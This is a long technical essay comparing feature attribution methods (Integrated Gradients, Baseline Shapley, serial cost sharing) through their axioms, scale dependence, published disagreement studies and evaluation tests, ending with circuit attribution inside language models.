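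Every polynomial can be written as a combination of powers of weighted sums in this way. Non-decreasing positivity extends the result to other smooth functions, because it keeps the attributions of two models close when their slopes are close. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn thus prove that IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

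A second route uses symmetric monotonicity. If the slope for feature i in one model is nowhere larger than the slope for feature j in another, then the attribution of i per unit of change in i cannot be larger than the attribution of j per unit of change in j. The axiom also requires zero attribution for features that do not change.

This axiom determines the attribution to x₁ in the running example, x₁x₂². The slope of x₁x₂² with respect to x₁ is x₂², and so is the slope of x₂³/3 with respect to x₂. The second model uses only x₂ and rises by 1/3 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so x₂ gets 1/3. Because the slopes match, x₁ must also get 1/3 in x₁x₂², as it does under IG.

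Comparing different features selects IG. Comparing the same feature across two models would not, since every average over monotone paths passes that weaker test. The comparison between different features is hard to justify independently. In x₂³/3, the slope for x₂ depends on x₂ itself, so x₂ must pass through the low slopes before it reaches the high ones, but in x₁x₂², the slope for x₁ depends on how far x₂ has already moved. Treating the two cases alike assumes that the features advance together, which is the point in dispute.

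Both results extend to networks with ReLU and max layers wherever IG is defined. For these networks, symmetric monotonicity must either be paired with non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom or be restated to compare small finite changes instead of slopes. Another characterization, which uses the monomial rule and its continuity condition, covers only analytic functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn connect it to ReLU networks by replacing each ReLU with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + exp(αz))/α. As α grows, softplus approaches the ReLU, and IG for the smoothed network approaches IG for the original, provided almost every point on the straight line is off the creases. IG is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but every smoothed version gives 1/2 to each feature.

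### Demand monotonicity and the serial method

IG does not satisfy demand monotonicity. This axiom requires that if the output never falls when feature i rises, then raising the explained value of i, with everything else fixed, must not reduce i's attribution. The name comes from cost sharing, where nobody should pay less by demanding more.

IG violates this axiom for min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), where its attribution to x₁ drops to zero as soon as x₁ exceeds x₂. IG also violates it for x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), taken as 0 at the baseline, which has no crease like the one min has at x₁ = x₂. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 1 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75, but IG's attribution to x₁ falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Baseline Shapley's attribution to x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Baseline Shapley always satisfies the axiom, because raising x₁ never lowers the value of coalitions that contain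 x₁ and leaves the others unchanged.

The area picture explains the difference. Under scale invariance, raising x₁ stretches the path sideways, so x₂ is lower than before when x₁ passes any given value. If the interaction is concentrated between the old path and the new one, x₁ loses credit. Edge paths avoid this because x₂ has moved either completely or not at all by the time x₁ moves.

Sundararajan and Najmi use this axiom, along with linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance, to characterize Baseline Shapley. Their proof, like their 2020 proof for IG, rewrites an attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues objected that a method might give negative shares in those problems, while cost-sharing theorems assume that shares are never negative. Adding non-decreasing positivity closes this gap in both proofs because it rules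 out negative shares for models as well.

Economists had already shown that different axioms single out different methods. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995; journal version 1999) considers four axioms for methods that satisfy additivity and dummy. Scale invariance and proportionality single out the Aumann-Shapley method, from which IG derives. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity allow any average over orders, and adding symmetry makes the orders equally likely, which gives Baseline Shapley. Demand monotonicity and a cap on each share when the goods are interchangeable single out serial cost sharing, the equal-speed path described earlier.

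*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) originally defined the serial rule for a single good. With n users, the one with the smallest demand, q₁, pays 1/n of the cost of nq₁. The user with the second-smallest demand, q₂, pays that amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of raising the remaining n − 1 users from q₁ to q₂, and so on. In the bonus example, both deposits rise together to 5, where the bonus is still zero. The larger deposit then rises alone to 15 and gets the whole bonus of 8.

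| | IG | Baseline Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demand monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proportionality | Yes | No | No |
| Cap for interchangeable goods | No | No | Yes |
| Bonus for deposits of 15 and 5 | 6, 2 | 5.5, 2.5 | 8, 0 |

Friedman and Moulin prove that no other combination of these four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy. In particular, no method that satisfies additivity and dummy also satisfies both proportionality and demand monotonicity, so anyone who wants both has to give up one of them or additivity.

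The serial method's weakness is that its attributions depend on the features' units. In the running example, both features go from 0 to 1, so its path is the diagonal and it gives the same attributions as IG, 3.33 and 3.67. If we record x₁ in half-units, so that it goes from 0 to 2, the serial attributions become 4.67 and 2.33.

### Changing the scale of a feature

Affine scale invariance protects IG against changes of unit, but not against curved changes of scale. Suppose a dataset contains z = x₂² instead of x₂. The model is then

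f = 2x₁ + √z + 4x₁z

and the explained input is still (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). Every prediction is the same as before. The interaction is now a plain product, so IG splits the 4 equally and gives 4 to x₁ and 3 to z. Its ranking has reversed. Baseline Shapley stays at 4 and 3, because it uses only the outputs at the corners, which do not change.

Other scales give other answers:

| Second feature recorded as | IG | Baseline Shapley |
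|---|---|---|
| √x₂ | 2.80, 4.20 | 4, 3 |
| x₂ | 3.33, 3.67 | 4, 3 |
| x₂² | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| x₂⁴ | 4.67, 2.33 | 4, 3 |

A straight line in the new scale is a curve in the old one, so choosing a scale is equivalent to choosing a path. If we replace x₂ with a suitable power of itself, IG can give x₁ any fraction of this interaction strictly between 0 and 1.

Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, turned the objection into an axiom called ordinality, which requires shares to stay the same under essentially any increasing change of scale. Sprumont used ordinality in characterizing the Shapley-Shubik method and noted that the Aumann-Shapley method violates it. Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, repeat Sprumont's example about the cost of travel from two places. The Aumann-Shapley shares are 5/3 and 4/3 if both variables are distances but 3/2 each if they are travel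 times, although the trips and the total cost are the same.

No method that satisfies additivity and dummy can be both ordinal and proportional. Sprumont's ordinal proportional method has both properties but gives up additivity. It uses a model-dependent path along which each feature's credit grows at a constant rate. In the running example, it gives about 3.75 to x₁ and 3.25 to x₂, whichever way one records the second feature. Koster's *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (1998) studies an ordinal version of the serial method that gives up additivity for a similar reason.

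A possible objection to IG is Sprumont's argument, reported by Koster, that shares should not depend on the conventions used to measure demand. Many features have only conventional scales. Common image formats, for example, store roughly the square root of a pixel's light intensity, so halving the stored number cuts the light to about a quarter. Nothing about a photograph determines whether dimming it by half should mean halving the stored numbers or halving the light. If an analyst could equally well have used income or its logarithm, any difference between the two IG rankings comes from the analyst's choice.

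In other cases the scale is meaningful. Two deposits in the same account are both amounts of money, so it would be unreasonable to square one of them before dividing the bonus. Symmetry also assumes a common scale. IG divides x₁x₂ equally at (1, 1), but if we record x₂ as its square, the two features are no longer interchangeable in the formula, and IG gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

Baseline Shapley depends on a different convention, the number of columns. Suppose x₂ is annual income, and the dataset splits it into twelve equal monthly amounts that the model adds up. IG still gives 3.33 to x₁ and 3.67 to income as a whole. Baseline Shapley now gives 3.39 to x₁ and 3.61 to income, which reverses its ranking. It adds the twelve columns one at a time, like the small steps that led from Baseline Shapley to IG. *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* (Sprumont, 2005)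 characterizes that method using conditions about merging and splitting. Someone who can defend the scale of a feature but not the division into columns therefore has a reason to use IG, and the reverse situation favors Baseline Shapley.

### Which axioms have a reason behind them?

Completeness matters when someone uses the attributions as amounts, and dummy matters when someone wants to know which inputs the model uses. Non-decreasing positivity rules out negative attributions that would make no sense to a reader. Affine scale invariance is equally easy to defend, because an explanation should not depend on whether temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

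Linearity is clearly useful for ensembles, where one wants the explanation of an average of models to be the average of their explanations. For a single network that nobody intends to split into parts, linearity mainly serves to make the theorems provable.

The case for demand monotonicity depends on whether users compare predictions. If two applicants differ only in income, and the model never lowers a score for higher income, giving the higher income less credit is confusing. A plot of income's attribution against income could slope downwards even though the model's response slopes upwards. The axiom matters much less when the user only wants to divide one score.

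Proportionality is convincing for amounts of the same thing, and also for models that depend on a weighted sum. For example, if two features add 3 and 1 to a logistic regression's baseline log-odds of −2, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88. IG divides this rise into 0.57 and 0.19, keeping the 3 to 1 ratio. Baseline Shapley gives 0.61 and 0.15, a ratio of about 4 to 1. A lender who explains both the log-odds and the probability might reasonably want the same proportions in both.

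The serial method's cap makes sense when the features stand for people who share a bill, because it protects small users from the costs that large ones cause. When the output is a gain, the same cap leaves the smaller depositor with nothing. *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) replaces the cap with the condition that when a group of users raise their demands, not all of them should pay less. This condition also rests on the claims of people with demands, so the reason for it does not apply to features such as pixels.

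Symmetric monotonicity and the monomial rule serve mainly to secure uniqueness. So does proportionality when the features are, for example, age and income in a model with no underlying sum. The derivation for x₁x₂² applied proportionality to (x₁ + 2x₂)³ and (x₁ + x₂)³, neither of which was the model being explained, and then used linearity to obtain the result for x₁x₂². Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and they suggest reading the more specific axioms as descriptions of the contexts in which IG is preferable.

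## How large are the differences in practice, and can a test settle them?

On real data, complete methods often rank features similarly but occasionally give very different attributions. The difference depends on how strongly the features interact between the reference and the explained input, so it varies widely across published comparisons.

### Shapley values against the straight line

Ward and colleagues built an example in which the two methods increasingly disagree. They drew 300 points around (0, 0) and 300 around (1, 1), both stretched along the diagonal, and randomly assigned each point to one of two classes, with probabilities given by a formula. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on these 600 points. Then they explained 20 points on the diagonal with Baseline Shapley and Generalized Integrated Gradients, averaging each method's attributions over the 600 points as baselines.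 They repeated this after adding 25, 100 or 200 background points, scattered evenly over a wider area, to the training data, but kept the same baselines.

| Background points | Baseline Shapley: ratio of x₁ to x₂ | Straight line: ratio of x₁ to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 | About 1 |
| 25 | Starts to rise | Rises less |
| 100 | Above 2 at its highest | Little change |
| 200 | As high as 6 | Little change |

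The background points gave the model data near the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it previously had almost none. The edge paths pass near those corners, while the straight line mostly stays between the two clusters. Ward and colleagues conclude that the straight line is more robust where the model is uncertain, though they decline to call either method better.

However, the formula behind the classes suggests that the stability of the straight-line attributions doesn't make them more accurate. The probability of the second class is practically 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and practically 1 at (1, 0) and (1, 1), so x₁ alone decides the class at the corners. On the diagonal, the probability changes near the centre, where both features matter about equally. For the true probabilities, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Baseline Shapley therefore gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the straight line gives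 about 0.5 to each. As the model learned the corners, its Shapley values moved towards those of the true function. The straight-line attributions stayed stable because the model changed little near the diagonal.

Ordinary credit data produce milder differences. Belahcen and Mussard took 138 low-scoring loan applicants from the German Credit dataset and found a modified application for each that would succeed, changing about 2.5 features on average. Dividing the interaction terms in many small steps, rather than equally, changed the ranking of the features in 17 cases (12.3%), mostly those with large interaction terms. This rate measures only how often the rankings differ, not which is better, though Belahcen and Mussard describe it as a measure of faithfulness.

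One applicant's score rose by 0.657. The checking account ranked first under both rules, with 0.333 under equal sharing and 0.439 under small steps. Credit history received 0.177 under equal sharing and 0.093 under small steps, which moved it from second place to third, behind loans held elsewhere.

Belahcen and Mussard's heart-disease example is weaker evidence. It concerns one selected pair of patients and one interaction term, shared by cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram measurement. Cholesterol's share of that term changes sign, and they warn that equal sharing could misdirect treatment. But the sign change is in this share, not in cholesterol's total attribution, which also includes its main effect and its shares of any other terms.

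Feng and colleagues compared IG with Baseline Shapley on ReLU networks, each trained on 10,000 simulated cases with added noise. Their first function was additive, so the methods agree exactly on the true function, and the small gaps between them on the network came from its imperfect fit. Their second function had eight features and included the terms x₁x₂, 0.5x₃x₄², 2max(x₅, x₆) and 1.5|x₇ + x₈|. It produced larger gaps, but those for the network were not much larger than those for the true function. Feng and colleagues judge the differences "not excessively big" and recommend Baseline Shapley because it also works for decision trees.

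They show histograms without summary figures, but we can calculate some of the gaps for the true function. Each feature ranges from −1 to 2 and has a baseline value of 0.5. For x₃, the gap is at most 0.28, compared with a main effect of up to 1.69. The absolute-value term can produce a wider gap. At x₇ = −1 and x₈ = 2, the sum of the two features stays at 1 along the straight line, so IG gives them −2.25 and 2.25 from this term, while Baseline Shapley gives them −1.5 and 1.5.

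### Why published disagreement rates are higher

The most cited figures come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and almost none compared the attribution values themselves. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these concerns and applied them to six explanation methods on tabular, text and image data.

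The disagreement was often severe. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several predictions. For a network that sorts news by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001 across pixels. KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around the explained input, had a correlation of 0.90 on the same photographs, but they scored large image segments instead of pixels.

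These rates are a poor guide to how much complete methods disagree, because only IG and KernelSHAP are complete. The other four methods are LIME, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient, and gradient times input. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A linear model would produce the same pattern, because the gradient and SmoothGrad would return each feature's weight, while gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline would return the weight times the feature's value. Much of the measured disagreement may therefore come from methods computing different quantities, even where no features interact.

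Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners what they do when explanations conflict. Of the 14 who had faced this problem at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% described no way to resolve it. When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations, a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind a method or how recently it was published.

### Interactions or correlated features?

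In 2025, Fumagalli and colleagues proposed a framework that makes disagreements easier to interpret by identifying their source. It separates the choice of coalition value from the choice of how much interaction to count. The framework uses the functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into a constant, effects of single features and interaction effects. These parts resemble synergy functions, but they come from averages over data instead of one fixed baseline.

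It distinguishes three ways of counting interactions. A pure effect is the change when a feature moves first, a full effect is the change when it moves last, and a partial effect is the Shapley value. In the running example, 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), they are:

| Effect | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Partial (Shapley) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Full | 6 | 5 | 11 |

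Pure effects leave out the interaction term of 4 and full effects count it twice, so only the Shapley values add up to the total of 7.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves two results within this framework. If two methods use the same coalition value, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the interaction terms that contain it. If they count interactions the same way but one uses marginal values and the other conditional values, the difference comes entirely from dependence between the features. All three ways of counting use only coalition values, so the results do not cover IG.

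Their example is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ and x₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₄ varies around x₃. Under marginal values, the pure effect of x₁ is 0 and its full effect is 3x₁x₂. These differ because x₁ interacts with x₂. The feature x₄ has no interactions, but its effect still depends on the choice of values because it is correlated with x₃. The effect is 2x₄ under marginal values, and 2x₄ plus the expected value of x₃ given x₄ under conditional values.

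GRANITE searches for regions of the data in which the methods agree. It splits the data with a small decision tree, choosing the splits that reduce disagreement the most, and computes the explanations separately in each region. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bike rentals. For a boosted-tree model, these percentages of the original disagreement between explanations of single predictions remained:

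| Source of disagreement | 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions (full against pure effects) | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Correlated features (conditional against marginal values) | 36% | 16% | 11% |

A few splits can therefore remove most of the disagreement, for example by separating working days from other days. Splits work less well when effects vary smoothly, because the tree may then need many regions.

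Restricting the reference data to a region makes the methods agree, but it also changes what they measure. In the example model, take x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the product contributes 3. Over all the data, the Shapley value gives 1.5 to each feature. Within the region where x₂ is 1, x₂ doesn't vary, so x₁ gets all 3. The restriction has turned the interaction into a main effect of x₁, just as moving the baseline did for x₁x₂.

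### Disagreement between models

The same method can also explain two models differently. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with average accuracies between 79% and 83%. The study compared SHAP feature rankings only where all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. For some defendants whom both boosted trees and logistic regression rated high-risk, SHAP ranked prior convictions first for the boosted trees and age first for the logistic regression.

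Two models can predict the same class with very different probabilities, and they can respond differently to every other input. Accurate explanations of such models should differ too, so this gap isn't a failure of attribution. The study also used separate SHAP algorithms for trees and for logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap.

A control experiment with boosted-tree models probably did not test the effect of training variation. The models were trained on the same data with different random seeds, but the boosting program does no random sampling at its default settings, so the seeds probably produced identical models. That would account for their rank correlation of exactly 1, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that training variation explains nothing.

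### What deletion and insertion scores reward

Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore the highest-ranked features first. Both need a replacement value for removed features, and the choice of that value can determine which attribution method scores best.

In the running example with baseline (0, 0), Baseline Shapley ranks x₁ first and IG ranks x₂ first. A deletion test gives these outputs after one removal:

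| Replacement value | Output without x₁ | Output without x₂ | Better first removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | x₁ |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | x₂ |

Baseline Shapley's ranking scores better on the test when the replacement value is 0, and IG's scores better when it is 0.5. The insertion test gives the same results, because with two features, removing one leaves the same input as inserting only the other.

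The first result was certain in advance, because no method can do better than Baseline Shapley on the insertion or deletion test when there are only two features and the replacement value equals its baseline. Baseline Shapley splits the interaction effect equally between the two features, so their attributions differ by v(1) − v(2), and the feature that gives the higher output alone always ranks first. Inserting that feature first gives the higher output, and deleting it first leaves the lower one.

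One could equally design a test that IG is guaranteed to pass, by changing one feature slightly at random points on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and averaging the change in output per unit change in that feature. The averages are 3.33 for x₁ and 3.67 for x₂, which equal IG's attributions by definition.

The result can also depend on whether the test inserts or deletes features. In Chang and colleagues' eight-feature example, feature 8 has a larger effect than feature 4 when each is inserted first, but a smaller effect when each is deleted first. At the first step, insertion therefore favours their method, which ranks feature 8 higher, and deletion favours the Shapley value.

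Belahcen and Mussard ran an insertion test on handwritten digits. They changed the 109 pixels that differ between an image of a 1 and an image of a 7 from one image to the other, in the order given by each method. The score is the average probability of a 7 along the way.

| Ranking | Pixels changed to reach 50% | Pixels changed to reach 90% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, small steps | 4 | 6 | 0.893 |
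| Shapley, equal sharing | 5 | 6 | 0.892 |
| Size of the pixel change | 14 | 21 | 0.582 |

A random order scored 0.109. The test easily separates a good ranking from a poor one, but the two Shapley rules differed by only 0.001. That gap comes from a single pair of images, with attributions estimated by random sampling, so it is no reason to prefer either rule.

Removing features also creates inputs unlike the training data. Remove and Retrain, a test proposed by Hooker and colleagues, avoids this by training a new model without the top-ranked features and measuring the loss of accuracy. Krishna and colleagues object that users often have no access to the underlying model. The test can also mislead because the new model can use features the original did not use. Suppose the original model is f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁. Without x₁, the retrained model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so x₁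 looks unimportant even though it was the only feature the original model used.

### Where a synthetic ground truth comes from

Simulated data seem to offer a test, since the experimenter knows the function. Belahcen and Mussard use x₁x₂² + x₃, with all features going from 0 to 1, and treat 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂ as the true shares of the interaction. They call the equal split a "permanent, irreducible bias".

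But those are the shares along the straight line, and along the curve x₂ = √x₁ each share would be 1/2. The experiment confirms that their small-step method approximates IG correctly, but it cannot be evidence against a method that uses other paths.

A fairer ground truth has to come from outside the methods being compared. Frye and colleagues' outlier test met that standard because they chose which five features to corrupt before computing any attributions. The test could show whether a method identified those features, but not how much of a joint effect should be credited to each one.

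Sarpong and Commey report that benchmarks give incompatible results about which method is most faithful. They argue that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, including IG and SHAP, cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

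The theorem uses a weaker form of linearity than the usual axiom. This form applies only to additive models and requires a feature's attribution to be the same as if that feature's part of the model were explained alone. The theorem also assumes that the reference includes values of the feature outside the small interval the user is asking about, but within the range of possible inputs. Finally, it assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks can do this when the behaviour inside is also piecewise linear.

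An example with one feature illustrates this. Suppose the baseline is 0, the explained input is 1, and the user wants to know how the output changes as the feature goes from 0.9 to 1.1. Two models both output 0 at the baseline and 5 at the explained input, but between 0.9 and 1.1 one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of −1. By completeness, the feature's attribution is 5 in both, so the user cannot tell from it whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. A third model matches the rising one between 0.9 and 1.1 but outputs 10 at the baseline. Its attribution is −5, although the answer to the user's question is the same as for the rising model.

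The general proof works the same way. For any local behaviour and any number, one can adjust the model outside the interval until every complete and linear method returns that number. A rule that uses only the attribution therefore cannot distinguish a rising model from a falling one. In the worst case over the possible models, the rate at which such a rule correctly detects the behaviour of interest and the rate at which it correctly reports its absence add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

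The theorem does not help choose between IG and the Shapley value. Its counterexamples use a single feature, so there is no interaction to divide and all complete methods return the same number. The result shows that methods can agree perfectly and still fail to answer the user's question. It does not show, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

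*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves its own impossibility result, which needs only one group of correlated features. It overstates how much simpler its functions are than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, who also use very simple functions. It adds a constructive result, showing that scores for whole groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. They state that the attribution and the local slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50% of cases. That range holds if the baselines average zero, but the paper's stated conditions do not guarantee it. For example, n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8 meet those conditions, but the signs differ in only about 2%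 of cases.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and the other was to detect features to which the output is unusually sensitive. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

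The rule for reading the attributions, which treats a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature increases the output, probably explains part of the poor result on the first task. In a linear model with a weight of 2, a feature that is 1 below its baseline gets an attribution of −2, yet raising it increases the output. This error cannot occur if every baseline value is the lowest in the data, and IG generally did better with that baseline than with the mean. Dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from its baseline would correct the error in a linear model, but the theorem shows that no such correction works for every network.

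Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. A lender who wants to know whether a higher income would raise a score can enter the higher income and compare the outputs. Searching for unknown effects takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes to ten pixels can shift the output by more than 1%. The test has over 90% reliability and no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

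Direct testing works for these tasks because the model's outputs contain the answer, but those outputs don't show how to divide an interaction term. Running the model at every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1) would reveal the whole function 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂², but would not settle whether x₁ should get 1.33 or 2 of the interaction term's value of 4.

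## Does the same problem arise when credit is given to parts inside a language model?

The same problem arises inside a language model because its parts interact just as input features do. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers to predict the next word. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP block, a small network of units called neurons. A part's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given text. Researchers also study learned features, which are activation patterns that a second network has learned to detect. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that produce a particular behaviour.

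To find a circuit, researchers usually compare two prompts. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The altered prompt, which serves as the baseline, replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so the text no longer favors "Mary" over "John". The output is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The change in this output between the two prompts is the total to divide among the model's parts, which take the place of features.

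Activation patching runs the model on one of two prompts, clean or altered, but gives a part the activation it had on the other. Restoring a part means putting its clean activation into the altered run, and removing a part means putting its altered activation into the clean run.

### AND and OR

Suppose two heads behave like AND, so that the output is 1 if both have their clean activations and 0 otherwise. Restoring either head alone changes nothing, while removing either head alone lowers the output by 1. If the heads behave like OR, restoring either head alone raises the output by 1, while removing either head alone changes nothing.

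| Heads | Restore one alone | Remove one alone | Shapley value | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |

Restoring a head alone is the first step of an edge path from the altered run to the clean run, and removing a head alone reverses the last step. The first test therefore measures what Fumagalli and colleagues call the pure effect, and the second measures the full effect. Neither test is complete, since the scores here add up to 0 in one and 2 in the other, while the total is 1. Averaging the two tests gives the Shapley value for two heads, but not for three. For a three-way AND, the average is 1/2 per head, which adds up to 1.5, while the Shapley value is 1/3 per head.

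Unlike input features, parts inside a model can act in series. If head A sends a signal that head B simply passes on, restoring either head restores the whole output, and removing either removes it. Both heads score 1 in both tests because the tests count the same signal at two stages, even though the heads do not interact in the AND or OR sense. Scores can therefore add up to the total only across a set of parts that carries the whole signal exactly once.

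*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 117 million parameters. It searches for a circuit in each of the two directions, keeping the same number of connections both times. Connections found only by removal count as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as additive. In the name-completion task, the OR connections into a part came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads are backups for one another.

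Combining the two directions produced circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as removal-only circuits of the same size. Removing the combined circuits from the model damaged its performance more, because fewer backups remained. Chen and colleagues call this property "completeness", but they don't mean that attributions add up to a total.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* how backups can also arise inside a single head. A head divides a total weight of 1 among the words it reads. Suppose two words get 1/2 each and both carry the value 1, while a third word carries the value 0. Suppressing one of the first two shifts its weight to the other, so the head still outputs 1. The output falls to 0 only when both are suppressed. The slopes for the two words are close to zero,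 so gradient methods that use only the clean run miss both words. IG along a line that suppresses both words together would give each half of the credit, by symmetry.

Their remedy, GIM, changes how the slopes are computed. It spreads the head's weight over more words, so the slopes no longer vanish. It also corrects double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same number. If X = 3 feeds both 4X and 5X, the product is 12 × 15 = 180. The slope at X = 3 is 120, and multiplying it by the distance from 0 gives 360, twice the true change. GIM halves the slope to 60. IG doesn't need this correction because it uses the average slope between 0 and 3, which is already 60.

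### What replaces a removed activation?

The coalition values depend on what replaces a removed activation, and this choice can turn AND into OR. Suppose the output is 1 when two activations add up to at least 1.5, and 0 otherwise. Both activations are 1 in the clean run. If a removed activation is set to zero, removing either one lowers the sum to 1 and the output to 0, so the pair behaves like AND. If it is set to a mean of 0.5, removing one leaves the sum at 1.5 and the output at 1. The output drops to 0 only when both are removed, so the pair behaves like OR.

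*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that replacing activations with zero required larger circuits than replacing them with the mean, probably because zeros push later layers outside their usual range. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searched for the constant that harms performance least. On the name-completion task, circuits had a loss of 0.176 with this constant, 0.191 with activations from a matched altered prompt, 0.264 with the mean and 1.779 with activations from random prompts. Part of the advantage came from an easier test, since the optimal constant also gave random circuits the lowest loss.

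A circuit test can favour the replacement it uses, as deletion and insertion tests on input features can. *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit discovery (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), measured the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. It tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching each connection from a single slope. For name completion in GPT-2 small, the gap was 0.03 when EAP used activations from altered prompts, 0.29 with mean activations and 0.30 with optimised constants. But the test also removed connections by inserting activations from altered prompts, and Mueller and colleagues say this result was expected.

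They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, which gives a more independent check. The order reversed on this model, with EAP scoring 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimised constants and 0.73 with altered-prompt activations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Exact patching of one connection at a time scored only 0.28, although using fewer examples may have lowered its score.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score parts by looking for what the model's gradients have in common across paraphrases of the same prompt, which avoids the choice. Their rankings were about as good as those from the EAP family, or better, on twelve tasks in two small models. To evaluate the rankings, however, they still remove parts by inserting altered activations, which requires the same choice.

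### Integrating over the input or over a layer

EAP-IG replaces EAP's single slope with the average slope along a path. The original version moves the input in a straight line from the altered prompt to the clean one. A later version moves a layer's activations in a straight line. The two paths differ because activations generally follow a curve when the input follows a line.

Suppose a single input x goes from 0 to 1 and produces the activations a₁ = x² and a₂ = x, and the output is the running example, 2a₁ + a₂ + 4a₁a₂². There are three ways to use IG here:

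| Method | a₁ | a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the activations | 3.33 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Straight line through the input, conductance | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Straight line through the input, EAP-IG | 3.33 | 3 | 6.33 |

Conductance is the usual path-method integral, taken along the curve that the activations follow. EAP-IG over the input instead averages the slopes first, then multiplies by the activation's total change:

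EAP-IG = (a(1) − a(0)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂a dt

The first two rows are path methods that use different paths and rank the activations in opposite orders. The third is not a path method and leaves 0.67 of the total unattributed. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, states that EAP-IG satisfies completeness. That can be true when the path runs straight through the activations, but the table shows that completeness fails when the path runs through the input.

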